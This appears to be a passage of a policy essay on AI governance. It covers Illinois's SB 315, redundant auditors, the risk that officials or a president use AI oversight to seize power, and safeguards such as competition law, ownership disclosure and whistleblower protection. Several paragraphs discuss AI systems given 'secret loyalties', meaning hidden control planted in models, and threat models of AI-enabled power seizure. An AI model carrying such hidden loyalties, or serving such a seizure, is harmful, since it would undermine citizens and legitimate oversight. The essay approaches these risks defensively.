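Legislators don't have to wait for an equal and trusting society before regulating AI. Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously, even though the United States is very unequal and most Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively. Keeping the law may be harder than passing it, because nobody has yet had to defend an audit that embarrassed a large company.

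Safeguards need some independent institutions, such as an attorney general willing to sue and courts that companies obey. But a country can protect a few institutions much faster than it can change its distribution of wealth. Norway's experience with oil also suggests that honest institutions may matter more than equality.

Having several enforcers makes it less important to trust any one of them. If three auditors each have an independent 30% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is only 2.7%. This protection disappears if one company pays them all or one president appoints them all, because whoever corrupts one can then corrupt the others.

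The reply is therefore a good reason to protect courts and regulators while introducing safeguards, but not to postpone the safeguards until inequality has fallen. Reducing the influence of money in politics probably can't wait either. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Dougherty (2026) reports that when Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president had failed to pass similar laws because many of them were "captive to special interests". If he is right, the people who paid to prevent a federal law would also pay to weaken it if it passed.

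### How reforms could backfire

80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. An agency that can inspect every frontier model learns which ones would be most useful for spying on the opposition. If the agency can also order changes to the models, a president might use it to demand one that is loyal to him.

The new federal task force shows why this is a reasonable concern. The director of national intelligence chairs it, the defence secretary is a member, and it sends its findings to the president and his chief of staff (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). These officials need to know about cyberattacks by AI, and there is no evidence that they plan to misuse what they learn. But they also run agencies that could use AI against citizens. Misuse would be harder to hide if the task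 force also reported to Congress.

Illinois's SB 315 doesn't protect against a president who uses AI to stay in power. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and its rules for developers apply only to people and organisations outside government. Illinois probably could not control federal agencies anyway, so Congress and the federal courts would have to stop such a president.

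Publicity can also backfire. People who hear that AI makes it possible to seize power may try it, or may act first because they expect a rival to try. 80,000 Hours recommends less dramatic language and work that is hard to misuse. For example, a plotter could use a detailed account of how a coup might succeed but would gain little from a method for detecting secret loyalties.

Redistribution has risks if a small group already controls the state. Suppose a household earns $40,000 from work and receives $5,000 in benefits. An official who can cancel the benefits can take away 11% of its income. If AI eliminates the job and the government pays the household $45,000 instead, the official can take away all of it. Inequality would have fallen, but people would be more afraid to protest.

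The design of the payments can reduce this risk. Bell and Korinek advise against making people work for benefits if AI makes jobs scarce. A payment that everyone gets automatically also leaves officials fewer excuses to cut off their critics. Shares in AI companies might be safer still, because citizens would own them, but only in a country whose courts protect property from the government.

### Measures that make sense either way

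Competition law would reduce the fortunes that people can spend on politics, and it would make governments less dependent on one supplier. If an army bought equal numbers of AI systems from three unrelated developers, and one developer had installed a secret loyalty, it would affect a third of the systems, not all of them. But more competition could make developers less careful, as in the race model, where five hostile teams caused more disasters than two. Governments that break up AI companies would therefore need to hold all the new companies to the same safety rules.

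Limits on political donations and on officials taking jobs in the industry would also help under both arguments, because they would reduce the influence that unequal wealth can buy and make it harder for companies to get an audit law repealed.

Governments could require AI companies to disclose more about who owns them. Under SB 315, a privately held developer has to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded one has to name only owners of at least 50%, so it may have nobody to name. Applying the 5% rule to every developer would show whether the same few investors owned large parts of several rivals.

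Whistleblower protection could also go further. SB 315 bans retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, and gives other employees some protection if they report violations. An engineer who found a secret loyalty in an AI system might not be protected, because the loyalty might be neither a catastrophic danger nor a violation. A better law would cover any employee who reported an attempt to give someone hidden control over an AI system. It could also replace the employee's salary while the authorities investigated, so that people without savings could afford to speak up.
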